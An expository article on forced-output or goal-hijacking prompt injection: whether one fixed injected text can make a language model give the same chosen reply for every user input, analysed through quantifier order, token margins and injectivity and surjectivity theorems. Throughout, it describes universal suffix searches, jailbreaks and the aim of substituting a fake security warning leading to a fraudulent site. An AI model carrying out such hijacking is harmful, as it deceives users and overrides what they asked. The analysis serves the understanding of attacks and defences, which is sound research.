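# Whether an attack can force a model to give a chosen output for every input

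## What it means to force one output for every input

In a forced-output attack, an attacker tries to make a language model give one chosen output, whatever the user types. If the attack works, users who ask for a translation, a sum and the capital of Peru all get the same sentence back. The attacker uses a string of text, fixed in advance, that reaches the model along with the user's words. The string might be at the end of a prompt template that people copy from a website, or inside an uploaded document. Researchers call this goal hijacking and count it as a type of prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in material that a model processes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, describe a typical aim, which is to replace every reply with a fake security warning that sends the user to a fraudulent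 site.

Some attackers need exact wording because many applications pass a model's output straight to another program, which expects input in a fixed format, such as a database command. *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (Liang, Li and Yu, 2024) points out that an attack on such an application fails if the malicious output is in the wrong format, because the program can't parse it.

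### The model as a function

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each number with an embedding, a vector learned during training. The network uses the sequence of embeddings to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mapping from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token.

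A distribution isn't yet a reply. A decoding rule has to pick a token, append it to the text and run the model again, over and over, until the pick is a special stop token. For an input x, the probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model is a deterministic function f from text to text, giving the same output whenever it gets the same input. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. (The temperature setting sharpens or flattens these probabilities, and at temperature 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding.) The difference is large for long outputs. Suppose the attacker's chosen output has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them, in turn, a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding then always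 produces the output, while sampling produces it with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

When a model samples its replies, the same input can produce different outputs, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether an attack worked on that input, and they have chosen different ones. Zou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the ChatGPT and Claude models, but for Google's PaLM-2 they drew eight replies and counted a success if any one of them qualified. *FlipJev* (2026), a study of models that output a decision such as yes or no, counts a success only when most of ten queries give the wrong decision that the attacker wanted. An attack that works on one draw in five would pass the any-of-eight rule about 83 percent of the time and the majority-of-ten rule less than 1 percent of the time.

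### The attack and its limits

Write x for the user's input, S for the added text and y for the target output, and let ⊕ stand for joining two texts. With f as the model under greedy decoding, the attacker wants one S such that

f(x ⊕ S) = y for all x.

*Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack in exactly this form, with "all x" ranging over a distribution of normal prompts.

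Liu and colleagues specify that the joining sign means the joined text always contains the whole of both parts, so the attacker can't delete or reword anything the user wrote. The equals sign means the model has to output y and then stop, so Liu and colleagues include the stop token in the target. They call this the static objective. If the model gives the attacker's sentence and then summarises the user's document as requested, the attacker has reached what they call a semi-dynamic objective.

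The position of S varies between studies. Huang and colleagues append it to the user's prompt. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the user gives an instruction about some external data, such as a PDF, and the attacker adds S to that data. Liang and colleagues place S between two passages that the attacker does not control. If the model reads pictures, S can be an image that stays the same while the text prompts change. In *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the attacker instead fixes the text, and each user supplies a different picture. An attacker can adjust an image more finely than text, because a pixel value can change by a tiny amount, while a token can only be replaced with another vocabulary entry.

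The attacker may not alter the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies tampering with weights or training data separately, as poisoning. Many of the experiments let the attacker read the weights (white-box access) and use them to search for S. But the attacker does not have x. Liu and colleagues stress that whoever plants text in a document usually has to write it without knowing what the user will ask.

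### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

That last restriction decides which of two similar-sounding claims is the relevant one. Take a harmless target output, "Service closed.", with three inputs and two candidate texts, S₁ and S₂. The outcomes here are invented:

| User's input | Output with S₁ added | Output with S₂ added |
|---|---|---|
| Translate "good morning" into French | Service closed. | Bonjour |
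| What is 12 × 12? | Service closed. | Service closed. |
| Name the capital of Peru | Lima | Service closed. |

Every row contains a success. An attacker who could look at the question first would win all three times, by using S₁ for the translation and S₂ for Peru. But neither column is a success from top to bottom, so an attacker who must commit to one text beforehand will lose to somebody. In logical notation, the rows establish

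∀x ∃S: f(x ⊕ S) = y (for each input, some added text works),

while the forced-output attack needs

∃S ∀x: f(x ⊕ S) = y (some one added text works for each input).

The second statement implies the first, but the first doesn't come close to implying the second, as tests on real models show. Huang and colleagues picked one user prompt at random, ran a standard search for a suffix against that prompt alone, and then tried the suffix on 1,000 other prompts. Over 50 repetitions, the average success rate on the 1,000 prompts was 0.6 percent.

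An even weaker claim is that for every y, *some* complete input produces it. Here the attacker writes the whole input, and there is no user. Sound evidence for this kind of claim may not show that a forced-output attack is possible. Whether a theorem or experiment is relevant to that attack depends on who chooses the output and each part of the input, and in what order.

### Universal across inputs, targets or models

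"Universal" is an overworked word in this literature. An attack is universal across inputs if one added text produces one target on one model whatever the user types, which is the property in the definition above. Liang and colleagues call that property context independence. They save "universality" for something else, namely that the same method works whatever target the attacker picks. Their attacker wraps two fixed strings around a payload, which is a plain copy of the target output, and swaps the payload to get a different reply. If T(y) stands for the wrapper with y inside it, the ambition is

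∃T ∀y ∀x: f(x ⊕ T(y)) = y,

leaving aside that their text may sit in the middle of x. That is universality across targets *and* inputs. For any single y the whole of T(y) is a fixed text, so this claim contains the basic forced-output claim as a special case.

Universality across models means that a text built on one model also works on another. Most writers call this transfer. NIST likewise calls attacks "universal" when they work on a range of separate queries and "transferable" when they work beyond the model they came from. The usage isn't settled, though. Zeng and colleagues use "cross-image transferability" for a text that works with many different pictures, which under NIST's terms would be universality.

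An attack's success on many inputs is poor evidence that it will work on a model the attacker never had access to. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that universal attacks on AI agents transferred from one task domain to another, while suffixes from a gradient-based search transferred within a model family but failed on other families, especially on frontier models.

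### How a universal jailbreak differs

The best-known universal attacks are jailbreaks, which aim to get an answer to each forbidden question rather than the same output every time. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that is meant to get round restrictions on the model's output. A universal jailbreak does this for many requests with one text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such texts, images and sounds as reusable "master keys".

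Let A(x) be the set of replies that comply with request x. A universal jailbreak needs f(x ⊕ S) to be in A(x) for every harmful request x, while a forced-output attack needs f(x ⊕ S) to equal the same y for every x, harmful or not. The jailbreak is less constrained in one respect, since many replies count as compliance, but its reply has to depend on the request. Zou and colleagues encountered this requirement when they designed their search. They warn that if the search rewards only the first word of a compliant answer, it may find a text that overrides the user's question and changes the subject. Such a text would fail as a jailbreak, but overriding the question is what a forced-output attack is meant to do.

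Zou and colleagues' benchmark has the same split. In one half, the attacker tries to make the model output 500 exact strings, each between 3 and 44 tokens long. The attacker's tokens made up the entire user prompt in those tests, so there was no user input to overcome. In the other half, the attacker looks for a single suffix that works on as many of 500 harmful requests as possible, but any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. Neither half tests whether an attack can force one chosen output for every input, so people who cite the paper as proof that one suffix can force any output for any input are combining the results of two separate tests.

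The term "universal" is confusing because it doesn't always mean forcing one output for every input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) defines a universal adversarial attack as one that applies to arbitrary inputs. It then describes the universal jailbreak as an "instruction hijack" that provokes "a specific output" and also defeats safety training, although its example is a suffix that gets harmful questions answered. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) treats universality as a matter of degree, so one suffix can be more universal than another. That is a sensible way to compare jailbreaks, but it is much weaker than requiring an attack to work on every input.

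### From all inputs to a test sample

Nobody can check every input x. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible inputs even at a length of ten tokens. Researchers use a sample of inputs instead, both when they search for S and when they score it.

For the search, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, set the pattern. They describe the aim as minimising the loss for "all inputs" from a dataset, and then write it down as an average:

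minimise over S: E [ L(y, f(x ⊕ S)) ], with x drawn from the data.

They put S in front of x, which makes no difference to the formula. The loss L measures how far the model is from giving the target. In later work on text generation, it is usually −log p(y | x ⊕ S), the negative logarithm of the probability in the product above. The average loss can be low even if the attack fails completely on a few inputs, which a true "for all" would rule out. Zeng and colleagues partly address the worst case. During the search, they alter each training picture to make it as unfavourable as possible for the current text, then improve the text against the altered picture. But the outer part of their objective is still an average over pictures, and the worst case covers only alterations of the pictures they sampled.

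The usual score is the exact-match success rate. Huang and colleagues define it, for a test set of M prompts, as

(number of test prompts x with f(x ⊕ S) = y) / M,

and insist on "same" over "similar", because changing a single brand name in a sentence can reverse what it endorses. Their M is 1,000. Suppose a text scored 1,000 out of 1,000. By ordinary statistics one could then be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 percent of prompts *drawn from the same source*. For prompts from elsewhere the score gives no guarantee at all. The choice of source matters on the search side too: when Huang and colleagues built a suffix on 50 near-paraphrases of one request for health advice, it succeeded on 5 percent of the test prompts, against 92.6 percent for a suffix built on 50 varied ones.

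Looser scores are common, and they measure different things. Liang and colleagues report exact matches, prefix matches (the model outputs the target and then continues) and approximate prefix matches (the opening is nearly the target). Zeng and colleagues count a reply that "matches" the target, but in their illustration with the target "Yes", the model says yes and then describes a different bicycle for each picture, so only the opening is forced and the rest of the reply still depends on the user's input.

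Wallace and colleagues doubted that the strict version was possible for generated text. They reasoned in a footnote that a strong language model continues the user's text grammatically, so no trigger could produce one specific target regardless of the input, and they settled for outputs with similar content. Their model was GPT-2, which only continues text, and they placed the trigger before the user's words. A chat model trained to follow instructions need not continue the user's sentence, so the footnote's reasoning doesn't apply to it, though the conclusion might still be right for other reasons.

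There are four views on whether an attack can force one output for every input. The first is that every output can be reached. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many standard network components are almost always surjective, meaning that some input exists for every output, provided the attacker can set embeddings directly instead of typing tokens. The second is that the available solutions are trivial, because the added text can simply contain the target output for the model to copy. The third is that the attack already works, because in some tests fixed texts made open models produce the exact target on most unseen prompts. The fourth is that no fixed text works for all inputs, however well it does on a sample, because some possible input will defeat it.

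## What the attack requires of the model's input-output mapping

Once the attacker has fixed S, only the user's input x can vary, so the reply is a function of x alone:

g(x) = f(x ⊕ S).

The attack works if g is constant with value y. Let P(y) be the set of all texts for which the model outputs exactly y. Then x ⊕ S must be in P(y) for every x that a user might type.

P(y) must therefore be very large, but it can still be a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and S is a 20-token suffix. P(y) must then contain each of the 10⁴⁵ or so ten-token inputs with S attached, but only about one in 10⁹⁰ of all possible 30-token texts ends in S. So a model can translate, add and name capitals correctly on nearly all inputs and still have a suffix S that makes it output y whenever S is attached. Testing the model on inputs without S can't determine whether such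 a suffix exists.

### The margin at each token

The model produces y one token at a time, so g is constant only if the model picks the same token for every user at each step. Jiang and Haghtalab write the score of a candidate token i as b · hᵢ, where b is the internal vector the network computes at the last position of the text and hᵢ is a vector for that token. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The token's probability is proportional to exp(b · hᵢ).

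The margin at step k is

mₖ(x) = (score of yₖ) − (highest score of any other token),

with both scores computed after the model has read x ⊕ S and the first k − 1 tokens of the target. If m₁(x) is positive, greedy decoding picks y₁. The model then reads y₁ as part of its own text and picks y₂ if m₂(x) is positive, and so on up to the stop token. The attacker needs

mₖ(x) > 0 for every input x and every step k.

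The smallest margin over all inputs and steps must be above zero. The input with the smallest margin can differ from step to step. For example, the model might almost answer one question immediately instead of giving the attacker's sentence, but with another question it might give the sentence easily and then go on to answer when it should have stopped.

In this example with invented numbers, the target is again "Service closed." The second column gives the margin of the target's first token before the attacker adds any text. Suppose the added text raises every margin by the same amount.

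| User's input | Starting margin | After a shift of 2 | After a shift of 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "good morning" into French | −4 | −2 | 0.1 |
| What is 12 × 12? | −1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Name the capital of Peru | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| *Average* | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

A shift of 2 makes the average margin positive, but the user who wants a translation still gets one. A shift of exactly 4 produces a tie for that user, so the attacker needs a shift above 4. This threshold depends only on the translation request, and the other two inputs could have started at any margin above −4 without changing it. In a search that minimises the average loss, a bad failure still counts, because an input's loss grows roughly in proportion to how far its margin is below zero, but enough easy inputs can outweigh it.

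The equal shift is a simplification, because a real added text interacts with what the user wrote, so the shift s(x) depends on x. For each input, s(x) must exceed the amount by which the starting margin falls short of zero. If the text raised the second and third margins by 10 and the first by only 3, the average shift would be almost 8, but the attack would still fail on the translation.

The shift might vary partly because user inputs differ in length. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, pass information between positions by attention, which is a weighted average over the text so far. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows that in a fixed transformer with bounded attention scores, no single token's weight at position j can exceed some constant divided by j. A short S would therefore receive little direct attention if the text were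 long enough. But the constant can be very large. If the scores range from −5 to 5, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the bound limits direct attention to a 20-token S only when the text is longer than about 440,000 tokens. At ordinary lengths, the bound allows S to receive nearly all the attention.

For a few target tokens, no shift may be large enough. Suppose one token's vector lies exactly halfway between the vectors of two others. Its score is then always the average of their scores, so it can never beat both. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, explain that this could happen in real models because the internal vector has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Under greedy decoding, an attacker could never force an output that contained such a token. As the paper's title reports, such tokens are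 rare in practice, so a defender can't count on them.

### How target length matters under sampling

Under greedy decoding, a margin of 0.1 is as good as a margin of 10. If the model samples, the size of the margin matters because it determines the probability. When the target token has only one serious rival, its probability at temperature 1 is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ),

which is about 0.52 for a margin of 0.1, 0.95 for a margin of 2.9 and 0.99 for a margin of 4.6. More rivals make things harder for the attacker. In the extreme case, where all 31,999 other tokens tie for second place, it takes a margin of about 15 to reach 0.99. Lowering the temperature helps the attacker, since halving it has the same effect as doubling every margin.

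The probabilities of the steps then multiply. At 0.99 per token, the model produces a full 20-token target about 82 percent of the time, and at 0.95 per token only about 36 percent of the time. For a target of 44 tokens, the longest in Zou and colleagues' benchmark, the figures fall to 64 and 10 percent. To get a 20-token target 95 percent of the time, an attacker needs an average probability of about 0.997 per token.

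No attack can make the map constant when the model samples from its full distribution. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so some other reply always remains possible. The attacker can only achieve a weaker condition, such as a 95 percent chance of y for every x. For the same reason, a sampling model has some chance, however tiny, of producing any text without an attack. They add that greedy decoding may still be unable to produce some texts, because a token can have a positive probability for every input without ever having the highest.

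### Whether distinct internal vectors prevent the collapse

The attack needs a vast number of different texts to produce the same reply. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems at first to rule this out: in standard transformer language models, the map from prompts to b, the internal vector at the last position, is injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors.

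The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, for instance by having an attention head copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same vector with probability zero. The result holds for all pairs of prompts up to a fixed length because there are finitely many of them. It also holds after training, because a step of gradient descent can't turn a spread-out distribution of weights into one concentrated on a set with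 no volume.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. They compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart at the final layer, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the internal vectors at all its positions, and it recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small without error.

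All this also applies to a model under attack. If x and x′ are different, then x ⊕ S and x′ ⊕ S are different for any S, and so are the model's internal vectors for them. The attacker can't delete the user's words from the computation. Even if two users both received "Service closed.", somebody with access to the internal vectors could still work out that one had asked about Peru and the other about multiplication.

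The model's reply is a sequence of tokens, however, not a vector. *Injective and Invertible LLMs*, a slide deck by Mencattini and Nikolaou, lists three things that could be called a language model's output: internal vectors, probability distributions and tokens. Their theorem is about the vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends it to the distributions, so different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities as well. Under greedy decoding, then, different prompts can produce the same token only because of the last step, when the decoding rule keeps the highest-scoring token and discards everything else about the distribution.

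A model with two tokens and two-dimensional vectors is enough to illustrate this. Let the target token have the vector (1, 0) and its rival the vector (0, 1), and suppose three users' inputs, with S attached, produce these internal vectors:

- (5, 1), with scores 5 and 1 and a margin of 4
- (3, 2), with scores 3 and 2 and a margin of 1
- (9, −4), with scores 9 and −4 and a margin of 13

The three vectors give the target token different probabilities (about 0.98, 0.73 and 0.999998), but greedy decoding picks it every time because each vector's first entry exceeds its second. Any vector that meets this condition would work, so the attacker doesn't need to make the vectors identical or even close together.

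Some prompts must share the same most likely next token. There are 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts but only 32,000 possible next tokens, so at least one token must be the most likely one for more than 10⁴⁰ prompts. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, points out that many prompts ending in "answer with yes or no" get the same answer. It reports that thousands of people posted ChatGPT screenshots of this kind as disproofs of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover output tokens.

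The theorem also has limits. It treats weights and vectors as exact real numbers, while computers round them, and it guarantees that two vectors differ but sets no minimum distance between them. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, two sequences that match everywhere except at the end have final vectors that get closer as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) looked for coinciding vectors in Llama-3 and Qwen models and found none at full precision or with internal values rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because von Strauss rounded the values that the network computes for each prompt,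 while Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the stored weights.

Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between GPT-2 vectors rises at short prompt lengths and then levels off, while von Strauss found that separation in the hardest cases shrinks as the context grows. The choice of measure may explain much of this difference, because von Strauss divides the distance by the number of tokens in which the two prompts differ, and long prompts usually differ in more places. Neither finding is much evidence about whether an attacker can force an output. If the model's arithmetic gives two prompts the same vector, they will share a reply, but such prompts are nearly identical and that reply could be anything. The attacker has to make prompts with nothing in common produce one chosen reply.

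Injectivity does help explain why the margin condition applies at every step. The model retains the information in the user's question after each target token, so it can return to the question at any point where the margin falls below zero. Forcing the opening of a reply makes the rest easier to force, because the model then has that opening to continue, but the information that could divert the reply remains.

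### Why surjectivity is a different requirement

Two simple functions show that surjectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be vulnerable to a forced-output attack. Jiang and Haghtalab mention both functions for other purposes.

Consider first a program that repeats whatever text it receives. It is surjective, because anyone who wants a particular output can type it. But if a user writes x and the attacker adds S, the program returns x ⊕ S, which changes whenever x changes. No S can make that output constant, so the program is completely safe from forced-output attacks even though every output is reachable. (The program is also injective from text to text, and that alone would rule out the attack, since no two users could ever get the same reply.)

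Conversely, an attack can succeed on a model that isn't surjective. A network with all its weights set to zero gives the same output for every input. If that output is the attacker's target, any S works, including an empty one, but no other output is reachable. More realistically, a capable model might reply "Service closed." whenever a certain code phrase appears, and a quirk in its output layer might prevent it from ever producing one obscure token. An attacker could use the code phrase to force that reply on every user, even though outputs containing the token are unreachable.

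An attacker's ability to force outputs implies that the model is surjective only if the attacker can force every target. In that case, for each y there is an added text S that forces y on all users, so any user's text with that S attached is an input that produces y. The converse is false, as the repeating program shows. A theorem that every output is reachable would therefore establish only that P(y) is never empty, whereas the attacker needs P(y) to contain a text for every possible user, all sharing the same S.

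## The argument that some input produces every output

The best theoretical argument that an attacker could force any output comes from topology. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that most transformers are surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. Their proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained. If they are right, safety training can make an output rare or hard to reach, but can't remove it. However, the theorem is about vectors, and attackers can usually enter only text.

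### What "almost always surjective" means

An architecture is a network with its weights left unspecified. Jiang and Haghtalab define an architecture as almost always surjective if, for all weights outside a set of zero volume, the network can produce every output vector outside a set of zero volume. The definition allows exceptions among the weights because a network with all its weights at zero produces only one output. It requires more than one surjective choice of weights because training might never find that choice.

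A line has zero volume (here, area) in a plane, so a dart thrown at random has probability zero of landing exactly on it. In the simplest case, a layer that multiplies a number by a weight w can produce every output unless w = 0, a single point with zero volume on the number line. Training involves a random starting point and random choices of data, so the final weights should also miss any given set of zero volume.

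One could object that training doesn't choose weights at random. Gradient descent tends to favour low-rank matrices, which flatten space into fewer dimensions and so can't produce every output. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that trained matrices are only approximately low-rank, so they shrink some directions greatly without flattening them. A layer that multiplies by 0.001 can still output 1, but it needs an input of 1,000. This reply preserves the theorem, but an attacker may need very large or strange inputs.

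### Why adding the input back makes a layer surjective

The main theorem is stronger than the definition requires, because it has no exceptional weights or outputs at all. It depends on two ordinary features of transformers. Layer normalisation, written LN, takes a vector x with d entries, subtracts their mean from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number from a list γ and adds one from a list β. However long x is, LN(x) is never longer than √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖, where ‖·‖ means length. The other feature is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its result. Most current transformers combine the two as

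g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where f is the layer's main computation. Engineers call this arrangement pre-layer normalisation. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective whenever f is continuous:

1. Normalisation confines the inputs of f to a ball of finite size, and a continuous function can't grow without limit on such a ball. So there is a number M such that f(LN(x)) is never longer than M.
2. Choose any target vector y. The equation x + f(LN(x)) = y is the same as x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x). The task is now to find a point that F leaves where it is.
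3. F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M. Draw a ball around the origin with radius R = ‖y‖ + M + 1. F sends every point of this ball to a point inside it.
4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point in place. Call that point x\*. Then x\* = y − f(LN(x\*)), so g(x\*) = y.

Less formally, f can move x by at most M, so at scales much larger than M, g looks almost like a function that does nothing. A continuous function like that can bend and fold space, but it can't leave any point out. The proof also shows that any input that produces y is within M of y.

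In one dimension the whole argument fits on a number line. The function tanh can serve as the normaliser, since it squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. (DyT, a recent replacement for layer normalisation, uses tanh.) Let f multiply by −2, so that

g(x) = x − 2 tanh(x),

and suppose the target is 1. Here M is 2, R is 4 and F(x) = 1 + 2 tanh(x). Since F(x) always lies between −1 and 3, F maps the interval from −4 to 4 into itself and must have a fixed point there. Applying F repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 2.52, 2.97 and then 2.99, where it settles. As a check, 2 tanh(2.99) is about 1.99, so g(2.99) is about 1. Repeated application happens to work in this case, but Brouwer's theorem doesn't promise that it will in general.

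This g produces every real number, even though it falls as x goes from −0.88 to 0.88 and produces 0 from three different inputs. Both the added x and the normaliser are necessary. Without the added x, only −2 tanh(x) is left, which stays between −2 and 2. If there were no normaliser, f(x) = −x would make g zero everywhere.

The proof also needs continuity, which depends on how layer normalization is implemented. When all the entries of x are equal, their standard deviation is zero, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator. Jiang and Haghtalab omit this constant from their formula and write that it doesn't affect their proofs, but this proof does need it. For example, if f(z) = z, every entry of γ is 1 and every entry of β is 0, then without the constant g would move every vector √d farther from the line of vectors with equal entries, and would miss all outputs within √d of that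 line. With the constant, g has no jump and the theorem holds, so it covers the networks people run in practice.

The same proof works for a sequence of vectors, because we can stack them into one long vector and let f be any continuous function of the whole normalised sequence, such as attention. A chain of surjective layers is also surjective, since we can work backwards from the desired output one layer at a time. A full stack of transformer blocks can therefore produce any sequence of output vectors.

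### Which components are surjective

The result depends entirely on how the parts are connected. Jiang and Haghtalab also analyse the parts on their own, and the most common ones can leave some outputs out of reach. In the table, "no" means that for a set of weights with positive volume, no input produces any of a positive volume of outputs.

| Component | Almost always surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
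| Any continuous layer with pre-layer normalisation and a residual connection | Yes, for all weights | The layer can shift its input only by a limited amount |
| Retention, a form of linear attention | Yes | Its output grows with the cube of its input |
| Softmax attention alone | No | A long input vector can lose nearly all its weight in the average |
| Two-layer ReLU or GeLU network alone | No | Some weights put a floor under an output |

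ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The small network 3·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) + 1 can never output less than 1, because both ReLU terms have positive weights. The same is true for any other positive weights, so the networks that can't produce every output fill a positive volume of parameter space. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, dips to about −0.17, so using it instead would lower the network's minimum output slightly but not remove it.

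In standard softmax attention, position 1 can only attend to itself, so a short output there requires a short input. To get a long output at position 2, the attacker would need a long input vector a₂ there. But for a set of weights with positive volume, the share of attention that position 2 gives to itself falls roughly like exp(−c‖a₂‖²), for some c > 0, which is much faster than a₂ grows. The output at position 2 therefore stays short, so with these weights no input produces a short vector followed by a very long one.

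Retention drops the step that turns attention scores into shares of a total. With one-dimensional vectors, its first output is a constant times a³, where a is the first input, so it can produce any number unless the constant is zero. In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab solve for one position at a time. The equation at each position has a cubic term that dominates far from the origin, and reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. For such functions, the Brouwer degree, a topological count of solutions, is always odd. It therefore can't be zero, so at least one solution exists.

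Older transformers normalise after adding the input back, so their outputs have limited length and can't cover all vectors. The only result for that design is a partial one about single layers.

The main theorem has two applications outside language. One is the diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adding a small correction that a network computes. If the network normalises its input first and the steps add no fresh randomness, each step has the form of g, so every possible image has some starting noise that leads to it. An attacker would need to choose the starting noise, which a user who types a prompt normally can't do.

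The other application is a transformer that controls a walking robot, taking all past observations and actions as input and producing the next action. A new observation vector arrives at every time step, so an attacker who controls the observations can solve for the vector that produces each wanted action in turn. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that some input, such as a video clip played to the robot, could induce almost any sequence of actions. The theorem provides the observation vectors, but it doesn't show that a camera could film a scene that produces them.

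### The GPT-2 experiment

Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the input, so Jiang and Haghtalab tried to find inputs for GPT-2. They chose 45 target sentences. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training. The other 25 were strings of up to 50 random words. For each target, they looked for a sequence of input vectors that would make the final layer's outputs, decoded position by position, spell out the sentence.

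In GPT-2, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so changing a later input doesn't affect earlier outputs. The search could therefore find one vector at a time, using gradient descent to bring each output closer to the target. It succeeded for all 45 sentences and took about 10 seconds per token on one A100 processor, so a 50-token string would take less than nine minutes.

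The random strings are the more informative half, because the model could not have used memory or grammar to produce them. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, in copyright disputes, a model's ability to output a sentence is poor evidence that it trained on that sentence if somebody was free to choose unusual inputs. The experiment is weaker evidence about attacks than it sounds, because the experimenters chose a fresh vector for each token they wanted and read the token off at the same position. A program that repeats its input would also pass this test, and GPT-2's residual connections carry each chosen vector to its own output with only limited disturbance.

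Experiments on ordinary generation are more impressive. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues put a single adjustable vector in front of a text and tuned it until the model, with its weights frozen, predicted the text token by token. With Llama-3.1-8B this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, including fan fiction published after the model's release, and for up to 792 tokens of random words. They required 99 percent of tokens to be correct, and when scoring they always gave the model the correct preceding tokens, even after a mistake. That allows about 15 errors in the longest passages, and a model generating freely could diverge from the text after the first one. Even so, one chosen vector determined hundreds of tokens through next-token prediction, a process the theorem doesn't cover. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of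 LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) is closer to the theorem's set-up, because its frozen model outputs an accurate multi-token text in a single pass from trained input vectors.

Kuratov and colleagues also calculate the maximum length of arbitrary text that one vector can specify. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough to specify at most 1,931 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Because precision is finite, one such vector cannot produce every longer text. Using more vectors raises the limit, and with 16 of them Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

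### From chosen vectors to typed text

An attacker who can only type text has far less freedom than these experimenters. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token typed must be one of 32,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. All possible texts could be listed, starting with the shortest, but no list can contain all possible vectors. Typed text therefore can't produce almost any of the possible output vectors, and Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts.

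Trying to produce one exact set of internal vectors would be hopeless, because at most one text produces it. This follows from the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) applies to GPT-2. The attacker, however, only needs to give the wanted token the highest score. Surjectivity guarantees that some input vectors do this, but not that any text does.

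Under greedy decoding, short prompts cannot produce every longer text, because each prompt produces only one output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 32,000 times as many 50-token outputs as there are prompts shorter than 50 tokens, so these prompts can produce at most about one in 32,000 of those outputs. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for prompts that are short compared with the answer. This limit gives little protection, because sensible sentences are a tiny share of all token strings and could easily be among the reachable ones. It also doesn't apply when the prompt can be longer than the output.

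Another problem, besides typing, is that the theorem concerns the outputs at every position, while a chat model generates its reply from the last position and adds each new token to its input. Jiang and Haghtalab study a simplified version with vectors in place of tokens. The transformer takes n input vectors and outputs b₁ at the last position. It then appends b₁ to the input and outputs b₂ at the new position. They prove that no choice of weights makes this two-step map surjective.

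The proof again uses normalisation and residual connections. Within a block, attention produces an average of transformed, normalised vectors, so its result has limited length. The feed-forward network also reads a normalised vector, so its result has limited length too. A block can therefore move the vector at any position by at most some constant, and the whole stack can move it by at most a larger constant C. In the second step the vector at the new position is b₁ itself, so

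‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C.

No input can produce b₁ = 0 followed by a b₂ longer than C. This limit does not apply to the robot controller, because it receives a new observation before every action and the attacker can choose that observation.

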